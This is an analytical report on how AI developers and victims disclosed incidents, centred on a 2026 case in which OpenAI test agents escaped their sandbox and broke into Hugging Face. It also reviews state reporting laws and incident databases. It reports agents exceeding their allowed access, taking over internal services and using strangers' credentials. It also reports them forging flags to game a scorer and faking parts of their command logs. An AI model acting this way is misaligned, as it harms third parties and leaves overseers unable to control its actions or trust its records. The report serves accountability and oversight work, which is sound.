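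An accurate warning about a powerful model also advertises it, so verifying a report wouldn't reveal why the company published it. It would help to know which incidents the company left out. Suppose a developer finds 100 cases of misuse in a year, and in 20 of them the model does something impressive. If it publishes half of those 20 and one in twenty of the other 80, the public sees 14 cases, 10 of them impressive. Even if every report were accurate, readers would get the wrong idea of what misuse usually looks like.

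Anthropic has published less selectively than that example might suggest. It promised in 2025 to release misuse reports regularly, and the malware library Malpedia lists a September 2026 Anthropic report under 37 of the company's labels for threat groups. But only someone with a full list of the cases Anthropic found, such as a regulator or an independent auditor, could tell how representative the published ones were.

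The direction of a company's errors would also help show why it makes them. Anthropic's mistake about the speed of the espionage campaign made Claude seem more powerful, but one mistake is little evidence of a pattern. If most of a company's corrections over several years scaled back its claims about what its models could do, carelessness alone would be a poor explanation, because careless errors should sometimes understate the models' abilities.

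Anthropic notified the affected organizations weeks before its November report, so they didn't need the report to learn that they were at risk. For everyone else, the report was a warning that such attacks were possible, but it contained no indicators they could search for. The report would look more like a genuine warning if Anthropic had already given indicators to security companies that could protect other organizations, and more like publicity if it had given them to nobody beyond the targets.

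Internal messages about the publication date would be the most direct evidence. They could show whether the security team chose the date because the investigation had ended and the targets were safe, or whether the marketing team wanted it to coincide with a product launch or an investor meeting. The company holds these records too, but a court or regulator might be able to obtain them.

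## The intrusion at Hugging Face, July to September 2026

Only Anthropic had the records of the espionage campaign it reported, but when AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two companies each held part of the evidence. They did not discover until July 20 that they were investigating the same event.

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can attack flawed software, and had turned off some of its usual safeguards for the test. Without instructions from OpenAI to do so, agents running these models got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained credentials and some private data.

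### Six weeks of disclosures

The public learned in stages what had happened. The table draws mainly on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the notice OpenAI (2026) first published on July 21 and later updated, and two documents from August 26: OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, conducted the investigation with Redwood Research, another research organization.

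| Date in 2026 | Who | What they disclosed | What changed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI system had broken in; the model was unknown | OpenAI identified the models on July 21 |
| July 21 | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a "pre-release model"; they wanted the test's solutions | OpenAI reclassified the second model on July 28; METR reported a different main motive on August 26 |
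| July 27 | Hugging Face | A timeline of about 17,600 actions | Hugging Face corrected the duration, the description of some datasets and the role of third parties |
| July 28 | OpenAI | The models had also used four accounts on four other services | OpenAI described two of these in more detail on August 26 |
| July 29 | OpenAI | The security company CrowdStrike was checking its findings; METR and Redwood would publish their own | The reviewers made two more visits than planned |
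| August 5 | OpenAI, at the Black Hat security conference | The agents had breached OpenAI's own systems before they reached Hugging Face | OpenAI added earlier warning signs on August 26 |
| August 26 | OpenAI | How it learned its role; activity on Hugging Face as early as May 13 | California alleged in November that OpenAI still lacked transparency |
| August 26 | METR and Redwood | About 700 agents took part in the attack | No known correction |

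Hugging Face published its first notice three days after it cut off the intruder. It advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts, and said it was still working out whether the intruder had reached any customer or partner data. These were sensible things to publish early, because users could act on the advice without knowing who was responsible.

The company was less careful about the model. It wrote that it didn't know whether the attacker had used "a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one." Both guesses were wrong, because OpenAI itself had relaxed the model's safeguards for a test.

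Hugging Face also gave two counts in the same notice, "more than 17,000 recorded events" and "tens of thousands of automated actions." The later timeline supports the lower count. *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face*, by the security company Vectra AI, used the higher count and reported that Hugging Face had reconstructed the attack in about an hour, although Hugging Face had written "hours."

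### How the two companies corrected themselves

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists several changes that Hugging Face made to its July 27 timeline. The company clarified that the whole campaign had lasted about four and a half days and that the agents had spent about two and a half of those inside Hugging Face's infrastructure. Its earlier description of five customer datasets had suggested that they held the answers to the test. On July 30 it wrote instead that the datasets' names and files appeared to be connected with such tests.

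The most important correction for other companies concerned Modal, a cloud computing provider. The agents launched part of the attack from an application that one of Modal's customers had left unsecured. They did not breach Modal's own platform, though early readers could easily have thought they had. Hugging Face also clarified that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's test.

Dubach argues that such changes don't mean public reporting failed, though making them silently would be a failure. That is a good standard, but Hugging Face didn't always meet it. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, noticed on July 29 that the company had "quietly" edited its post to clear Modal, so anyone who had read it a day earlier had no reason to look again.

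OpenAI put dated updates at the top of its July 21 notice and left the original text below them, which preserved the record of what it had first claimed. But it did not mark the outdated sentences, so a reader who skips the updates will still read that one of the models was "pre-release."

### How OpenAI learned that it was responsible

In its July 21 notice, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally," but gave no date. A reader could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI had caught its agents attacking Hugging Face, or at least had learned of the attack without help.

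A week later Reuters reported that OpenAI hadn't connected its agents to the attack until several days after it ended. According to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify them. The dates in OpenAI's August report, however, match Reuters's account of the delay.

| Date in July | What happened |
|---|---|
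| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off the agents |
| 16 | Hugging Face publishes its first notice |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems |
| 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacts Hugging Face again |
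| 20 | Hugging Face replies that it has already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The matching credentials showed that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its records. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls the exchange about the credentials a favorite detail from the Black Hat talk, where OpenAI first described it publicly.

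The July 21 sentence was therefore accurate but misleading. OpenAI's team did discover the agents' activity inside OpenAI, but not until July 19, six days after Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its own systems.

OpenAI also omitted from that notice several warning signs its staff had seen. In late May an internal team watched an agent use an improvised message board and saw cases of internet access that the rules didn't allow. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) featured this alert prominently on August 26, two months after it occurred.

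On July 4, the agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, found that agents had taken control of the service, fixed the weakness and cleared the message board. It believed it had solved the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI resumed its security tests on July 7, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

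OpenAI may not have understood on July 21 how these events were related. It says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or its significance. But its staff had already investigated the June alert and the July outage, so it could have written that it was checking whether earlier security incidents were connected. Readers would then have known that the public account might get worse, and OpenAI would have committed itself to very little.

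### How many agents and which models

Hugging Face first described an "agent framework" and later "an autonomous AI agent." Many people, including reporters, wrote about "the agent" as if there were only one. On August 26, METR reported that about 1,200 agents had used the message board between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in total.

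Each of the 700 agents was one run of a model working on its own task, and many were runs of the same model. METR found that the research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. An outsider who saw only the commands arriving at Hugging Face would have had difficulty telling how many separate runs had produced them.

The figure of 700 is an estimate. METR counted only agents that had used the main message board, and some of those may have helped with the attack only briefly. METR believed that the agents in its data produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, so the true number of participants is unlikely to be very different unless many agents worked without using the board.

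OpenAI's account of the models involved changed more because of its wording than because of new evidence. On July 21 it attributed the attack to a combination of models, "including" GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed pre-release model. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, encouraged the idea that there were others when he told Fortune, "we mentioned two of them, but we said it's a combination of different models."

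"Pre-release" also suggested that the public would soon be using the second model. On July 28 OpenAI said the model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release and had since deactivated. The August report names only these two models in the Hugging Face intrusion, though METR couldn't rule out a small contribution from others.

OpenAI had said by mid-August that Astra, its next major model, was not involved. In its report, it disclosed that a third model had taken part in a different attack. On July 19, agents running this model, which was from the same family as Astra but had different later training, regained control of one of OpenAI's internal services. The two statements are compatible because the third model was not Astra and did not attack Hugging Face, but someone who had heard only the first might have thought the problem was confined to one unusual prototype.

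### How many other services

How many companies the agents hacked depends on what counts as a hack. OpenAI reported on July 28 that only Hugging Face had suffered a "platform-level compromise", meaning that the agents got into the systems that run the service. It said the agents had also used accounts belonging to individual customers of four other services. They used two of these accounts in the attack and only read data from the other two. OpenAI also mentioned a few more accounts that agents had accessed in other evaluations.

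In the August report, OpenAI describes the two accounts that the agents used. One belonged to the Modal customer and the other to a user of a service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1." The agents also used an unstated number of public web tools, such as sites for sharing text or taking screenshots, without breaking into them. A headline writer could therefore count one affected company or five, or more if every tool were included.

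OpenAI also disclosed in August that its agents had used other people's Hugging Face credentials two months before the attack. On May 13, an agent looking for a missing file searched Hugging Face with a user's access token that was already exposed online. On May 26, other agents found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository and a small web application on the site. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the May 26 activity was connected to the July attack.

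This information was easy to miss. It appears on page 7 of a 37-page report, and OpenAI left it out of the timeline in its shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). That timeline goes from an agent's first note on the message board on May 12 to the first unintended internet access on May 26, and Hugging Face doesn't appear in it until July. The May activity did far less damage than the July attack, but it matters for judging whether July was an isolated event, because it shows that agents were already using strangers' credentials on the same website.

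### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

On July 21 OpenAI wrote that the models had been looking for solutions to the test. Hugging Face and the security company HiddenLayer gave similar explanations. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* examined more than 500 files that the agents had left in public repositories. The explanation fitted what all three could see, since some of the data the agents opened appeared to be connected with security tests.

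METR found that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face for a different reason, which was to learn how an automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret piece of text called a flag. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag.

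The check didn't exist in OpenAI's version of the test. The agents could have submitted their flags and passed, so the attack gained them nothing.

METR's explanation is better supported because its researchers had the agents' reasoning traces. Files on a server can show which dataset an agent opened, but not why. OpenAI's summary from the same day also discusses the scorer, but it still describes the search for solutions as a primary driver of the incident. Some disagreement is reasonable, since reasoning traces can mislead and different agents may have had different aims.

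Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) went further and called the attack "an elaborate cover up." That description is accurate only if the agents were hiding their cheating from the scorer. In the cases METR saw, whenever agents reasoned about altering their records, the aim was to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people.

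### Why neither company could explain it alone

Hugging Face had its own server logs. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes the company as saying it also recovered logs that the agents had left on an outside system. From these logs, the company could establish almost action by action what the agents had done to it, but not which model they ran on, who operated them or what their aim was.

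OpenAI had the message board and the transcripts of each agent's actions and reasoning. It could have used these to answer all three questions, but nobody there knew to ask the questions. The test had produced tens of thousands of agents, and many of their transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word).

Hugging Face recovered no record of actions before the early hours of July 9, UTC, so Fortune's July timeline gives that date as the start of the attack. But OpenAI dates the relevant events from July 8, when its agents regained internet access.

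OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact from July 17 but didn't make the connection until three days later. If on July 16 Hugging Face had published the server name from its records, somebody at OpenAI might have recognized it at once. But it isn't clear when Hugging Face found the name or understood whose it was. Publishing it could also have implicated an innocent customer, since attackers often work through other people's computers.

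Exchanging technical details privately on July 17 would have avoided that risk. It might also have prevented some harm, because the agents were still active and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters on July 19. A company that suffers an AI-driven attack could routinely send such details to the large developers and ask them to search their logs, even if it has no reason to suspect any of them.

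### What the outside reviewers could see

METR and Redwood's review is the only account of the agents' behavior by people outside OpenAI who had seen its records. Three researchers spent six days at the company over three visits between July 29 and August 16.

| Term | What OpenAI and the reviewers agreed or arranged |
|---|---|
| Period | June 26 to July 13, chosen by OpenAI; nearly all the data came from July 7 or later |
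| Questions | Seven, including one that OpenAI added about whether the test itself had contributed |
| Excluded | Earlier incidents in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned fixes |
| Data | The main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning |
| Access | Interviews with nine researchers; no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure or to the research model |
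| Payment | None, but about $400,000 of free model use for the analysis |
| Redaction | OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public |

The review's most important limits were on the period and questions it covered. The reviewers could explain how hundreds of agents came to attack Hugging Face, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them in May or June. They also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims. Readers have only OpenAI's word about its missed warnings and its response, apart from whatever advisers such as CrowdStrike confirmed privately.

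OpenAI limited the reviewers to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company contained more than a hundred. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. METR says at the start of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. This practice is useful because readers who can't see what is missing still know that someone outside the company has looked at it and judged it unimportant.

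METR was also unusually frank about its own incentives. It depends on good relations with AI companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting reviewers in future. It admitted that this affected some judgment calls in drafting, though it stands by its conclusions.

The extra visits improved the review considerably. OpenAI had planned for two days, and for the first two visits the reviewers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. After the reviewers pointed out the limitations, OpenAI supplied almost all the transcripts of agents that had used the main board. Until the third visit, the reviewers thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage of a project, but it usually referred to a leading agent. A report published after the first visit would probably have contained that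 error.

Some problems remained even with the full set. The reviewers couldn't read so much text themselves, so they gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and describing the agents' conduct too charitably, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

The logs were not entirely reliable either. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents had faked part of the record of which commands they ran. All the examples METR found were small, obvious experiments, and METR doubted that it had missed anything larger. Still, when an AI system has been trying to alter its developer's logs, outsiders have less reason to assume, as they usually do, that the logs can settle a dispute about the system.

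### What officials and reporters still wanted to know

State attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve evidence before the company had finished its report. *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026), published on August 3, covered a letter from Republican attorneys general to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026), fifteen of them wanted OpenAI to keep all its records of the breach, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls. AI companies often delete logs on a schedule, so a request like this can be more useful in the first weeks than a demand for answers.

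Alabama went further on August 24, when its attorney general opened an investigation (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*) and issued a subpoena (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). The attorney general's office called the incident a "massive" data breach in the headline of its announcement. That word describes the agents' access better than the amount of data they are known to have taken. They reached many of Hugging Face's internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories, but Hugging Face identified only five affected customer datasets and found no sign in the logs it reviewed that they had copied its databases in bulk.

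OpenAI published its technical report two days after the subpoena. It had already promised the report in July, so the subpoena can't be why the report exists.

Forlini compared OpenAI's report with Hugging Face's and listed what was missing. OpenAI hadn't published the exact prompt it gave the agents, and it didn't respond when Fortune asked about this. Hugging Face had included code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's report was almost all text. OpenAI's report also left out the messages between agents that its staff had shown at Black Hat.

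The missing prompt is the most important item on the list, because it would help outsiders judge how far the instructions encouraged the agents to go beyond their task. METR partly filled this gap when it found that the agents were told to use only one specified weakness in the target software and warned that they would fail if they did anything else. The prompt is therefore unlikely to have simply invited the attack, but readers still can't see its wording.

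The complaint about the messages applies only to the technical report. In the summary it published the same day, OpenAI quoted several messages and some of the agents' reasoning.

In September, members of a US Senate subcommittee also sent Altman written questions, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argued that the true extent of the risk was unknown because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations." Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) also quotes OpenAI's reply that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the incident.

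OpenAI has released much more information about this incident than Amazon did about the outage involving Kiro, or Replit did about Lemkin's database. But OpenAI chose the period that outsiders could examine, which excluded most of the events that would show whether it had been negligent. The lawsuit could reveal internal records from May and June that METR never had permission to review.

### Whether publishing early helped

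Hugging Face's early notice helped its users protect their accounts. When OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials four days later, its staff already knew from the notice that somebody had attacked Hugging Face. They would probably have contacted Hugging Face about the credentials anyway, so the notice may have sped up the discovery by hours or days rather than made it possible.

The most valuable contribution of OpenAI's July 21 notice was to end the speculation about who was responsible. The notice also let other developers check whether their own test environments had similar weaknesses. OpenAI gave a similar reason for sharing preliminary findings, saying it wanted "to help defenders understand what happened."

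The early accounts misled people mainly where the companies interpreted the evidence. Hugging Face's count of recorded events was close to the final figure, but its guesses about the model were wrong. OpenAI was right that its models were responsible, but its explanation of their motive stood for five weeks until METR published a better one. OpenAI had prefaced that explanation with "All evidence suggests" after investigating the link for only a day. It could have published just as quickly and said it didn't yet know why the agents had chosen Hugging Face.

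Outside reporting also helped. Reuters correctly reported the delay in OpenAI's discovery about a week before the company gave its own account at Black Hat. Forlini's July article ended with a list of what nobody outside the companies knew, including when OpenAI had realized its role. OpenAI answered that question in its Black Hat talk, though it may have planned to do so anyway.

### Whether a race for attention set the dates

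The first-mover reward explains little about Hugging Face's notice, because no rival had the story and the company waited until it had removed the intruder. In the notice, the company explained that commercial AI models had refused to help analyze the attack, so its staff had used an open-weight model, and it advised other companies to have one ready. This advice suited Hugging Face's business, since it hosts such models. That interest may have influenced what the company wrote, but there is no sign that it affected the timing of the notice.

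OpenAI published one day after finding the connection, whereas Anthropic had taken about two months to report the espionage campaign. One likely reason is that OpenAI could no longer control when the story came out. Hugging Face knew who was responsible and had already told law enforcement about the attack. If Hugging Face or a newspaper had named OpenAI first, the company would have appeared to be hiding its role. This is a form of preemption, but OpenAI risked losing trust rather than an audience. Whether any law also required a prompt report is a separate question.

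That explanation is an inference from the dates, and OpenAI's stated wish to help defenders fits them equally well. Anthropic also had time to notify its victims privately, while OpenAI's victim had already gone public.

The chance of an audience influenced the timing of the Black Hat talk more than that of any other disclosure. Willison calls the talk "last-minute", and OpenAI was still investigating when it took place. METR's researchers began their second visit the same day. The conference let OpenAI tell the story in its own words to a large audience of security specialists, three weeks before the reviewers published. But the talk also revealed something unflattering to OpenAI, that agents had taken over one of its internal services before they attacked Hugging Face, and defenders learned this sooner than they otherwise would have.

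METR had the strongest reason to hurry if it wanted attention. After July 31 it had a draft on one of the most discussed AI incidents of the year, based on material no other outsider had. It went back twice for more data and published on the same day as OpenAI, which had invited METR in and could review the text. Its agreement with OpenAI may have kept it from publishing sooner, so the delay doesn't prove METR didn't care about being first.

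## Reporting laws and incident databases

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California already had a law requiring AI developers to report serious incidents, but it probably didn't cover the intrusion. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027, and public databases collect reports of AI incidents from around the world. Each of these laws and databases could help outsiders learn what a company knows, but most would have done little to make the reports in the earlier cases faster or more accurate.

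### What the laws require

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a "frontier model" using more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The company must report every "critical safety incident", of which there are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
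- A "catastrophic risk" leads to actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to bring out such behavior, and in a way that shows a material increase in catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

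The definition is worded almost identically in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The start dates in the table come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and from the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

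| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty starts | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours, as in New York |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
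| Public can request the report | No | No | No |
| Anonymized yearly summary for lawmakers and the governor | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |

In all three states, a developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A report of any other incident needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and the developer may amend it later.

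The European Union's AI Act has a broader definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) points out that the Act's "serious incidents" include violations of rights as well as threats to safety. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to notify national authorities within 15 days. They have 10 days if someone has died and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. They may submit an incomplete first report if a full one follows.

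Since August 2025, a separate article of the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. The Act doesn't require the authorities to publish the reports they receive.

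### Whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written within days of OpenAI's first notice, applies the American definition to the Hugging Face intrusion. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm on a scale that nobody has suggested occurred. The fourth, deception of the developer, has three conditions that must all hold. The last column of the table adds evidence that OpenAI and METR published in August, after Arnold and Llerena wrote the paper.

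| Condition | Evidence in July | Evidence added in August |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | The agents got around restrictions, but nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide it | Most wanted to fool an automatic scorer, and some faked records of their commands |
| This happened outside a test designed to elicit the behavior | The test measured hacking skill and didn't call for an attack on a real company | The agents' instructions allowed them to use only one specified weakness |
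| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | Limited damage and no injuries | About 700 agents took part |

The case that the first condition is met looks stronger now than in July, but OpenAI could still dispute it because the check that the agents wanted to fool didn't exist in its version of the test. A court would have to decide whether an agent can "subvert" monitoring that isn't there.

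Arnold and Llerena consider the third condition the hardest to meet, because the damage fell far short of mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. They may be giving the damage too much weight. The legal test is what risk the behavior demonstrated, and the agents did two of the things the law lists: they carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether this makes a far larger attack materially more likely.

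Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under the law, according to Mission Local. OpenAI and METR published their evidence about deception 16 days later, so unless OpenAI had already shared it privately, the state reached its view without the most relevant facts.

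The main weakness Arnold and Llerena identify is that these laws require a report only if an event has already proved serious, even though the report is supposed to give officials the information they need to judge how serious it was. The developer also makes the first judgment of seriousness, using records nobody else can see.

Later in August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). By then the company had little to lose, because it had already disclosed the intrusion voluntarily and a stronger law would make its competitors disclose theirs.

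The other cases fit the definition even less well. Neither the Replit database deletion nor the Amazon outage injured anyone or caused close to a billion dollars in damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer, but in the espionage campaign Anthropic reported, people deceived the model.

### Whether a deadline would have brought the report forward

The table shows when OpenAI's reports would have been due if the laws had covered the intrusion and the events leading up to it, with each deadline counted from the day of the event.

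| What happened at OpenAI | Date | Due under a 72-hour rule | Due under a 15-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A security alert led staff to agents in the hacking test | June 27 | June 30 | July 12 |
| Agents took over an internal service and caused an outage | July 4 | July 7 | July 19 |
| Credentials linked the agents to Hugging Face | July 20 | July 23 | August 4 |

OpenAI told the public about the third event on July 21, before either rule would have required it to tell a state office. Only the deadlines for the first two events could have mattered, since the agents didn't regain internet access until July 8. Under a 72-hour rule, both of those reports would have been due before the attack on Hugging Face began.

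Only a law that covered near misses would have required those reports, and they might not have prevented anything. OpenAI's on-call staff had far more information than a short statement would give a state official, and they advised that the test could continue. The reports might still have helped within the company. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the agents' message board, and a report that needed a senior person's signature could have led someone to ask what happened in June.

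The public still wouldn't have learned anything, because all three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to submit summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are also confidential, and both kinds of report go through Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center.

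Axios's sources said that some unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had hidden their reasoning or given a misleading account to the people monitoring them. If a model did this during ordinary internal use, the behavior might qualify as a critical safety incident, and California might already have a report about it, but Axios's readers have no way to find out.

The laws' protections for employees also encourage reporting to officials. In Illinois, a developer may not retaliate against certain safety staff who take a serious concern to the state, a federal authority or a manager. The list doesn't include journalists, so the law gives these staff less protection for warning the public than for warning the attorney general. Other whistleblower laws may still protect some employees.

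Another part of the laws could do more for accuracy. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The rule covers public statements, so it might have made OpenAI's lawyers check more carefully the misleading sentence in its July 21 notice about having discovered the activity "internally". OpenAI could reply that the sentence was about a security breach rather than catastrophic risk.

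Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the company follows its own published safety framework, which must cover how it identifies and responds to critical incidents. The company must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit and publish a redacted copy of the result. METR had no such right to see OpenAI's records from May. Wilson Sonsini warns that the audit requirement may make the Illinois law more vulnerable to a federal challenge.

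### How databases record an unverified claim

Incident databases are open to everyone, but they mostly depend on what others have already published. The AI Incident Database invites the public to submit reports, which its editors filter and organize. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents the editors added from May to July 2026, including a wrongful arrest from June 2021.

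About 15 of the new entries concern Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated election videos there and searched older local coverage for more. The search preserved incidents that international media had missed, but Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

An error in a news story can become part of an entry, so the editors use cautious wording. All but six of the 148 titles contain a word such as "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purported". This is fair to the people and companies named, but because nearly every title has such a word, readers can't use it to tell a confirmed event from a rumor.

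Incident 1604, for example, is titled "OpenAI Models Reportedly Compromised Hugging Face Production Infrastructure During Cybersecurity Evaluation". The word "reportedly" was still there on August 11, three weeks after OpenAI had confirmed its role. The later corrections didn't make the title wrong, because it doesn't mention the number of agents, their motive or what data they opened. The entry's only date, July 11, roughly matches when the agents got inside Hugging Face's infrastructure, but the campaign had begun two or three days earlier.

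A few titles are more informative because they identify who made the claim. In one, a Tesla driver "Reportedly Said Driver-Assistance Mode Was Engaged" during a fatal crash, which leaves open whether the driver was right. Two others describe false legal citations as "Court-Identified", so readers know a judge has examined them.

Atherton notes at the top of the list that the editors may also revise titles when they review older records. The roundup is therefore a useful record of how the titles were worded on the day it appeared.

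The monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, is more automated. It groups news articles about an event and uses AI to write the summary and decide whether the event was an incident or only a hazard. Its entry *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation After Charlie Kirk Assassination* lists twelve articles from September 2025, each with an AI-generated explanation of why the event counts as an incident. The explanations compare each article's claims with the OECD's definition but don't check whether those claims are correct.

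The twelve articles also provide less confirmation than they seem to. Six have almost the same headline, which suggests that several outlets carried one news agency's story, and two more are the same article on different editions of Mashable. The duplication isn't a problem here because the chatbots' false answers were public. But in a case like Replit's, a dozen copies of the claim that the data was gone forever would have given an automated system no sign that the claim might be wrong.

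The monitor can also reflect a correction, since its entry on PromptLock names the NYU researchers in the title.

Both databases could help with accuracy, though neither could have made any of these reports appear sooner. Instead of "reportedly", each entry would need to state who made the claim, who had the records and whether that party had confirmed the claim. For the Replit case, an editor could write that the user showed on July 18, 2025, that the loss was not permanent, and that the company confirmed the deletion on July 20. Reporters could easily have checked the claims against an entry like this.

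### Why people report their own mistakes

Wei and Heim studied how nine other industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, collect incident reports. They found that a reporting system usually serves one of two purposes, learning from mistakes or holding someone responsible for them. Few do both, because people are less willing to describe their errors to an agency that can fine them.

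Aviation separates incident reporting from enforcement. Pilots, mechanics and other workers send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because it has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator can't use the reports in enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

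This works partly because most safety incidents cause no harm, so nobody would otherwise hear about them. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents harmed no one and less than 1% caused major harm. OpenAI's June alert was an incident of this kind. The employees who handled it might have described it frankly to a body like NASA, especially if they couldn't get a manager to take it seriously.

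But copying the system doesn't guarantee that people will use it. American railroads have a similar program, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies had joined. AI companies might be even more reluctant, because they compete intensely and keep details of their models secret. Labor unions helped establish some of aviation's other voluntary programs, but AI developers have hardly any unions.

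Mandatory reporting removes the need for goodwill, but companies can still avoid it if the definition of a reportable incident has loopholes. Wei and Heim describe research by Kesari, which found that state laws requiring companies to report data breaches to the attorney general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10% on average. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there didn't report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole saw complaints about breaches fall by a further 13%. The definition of a critical safety incident has several similar loopholes, because deception counts only if it meets all three conditions.

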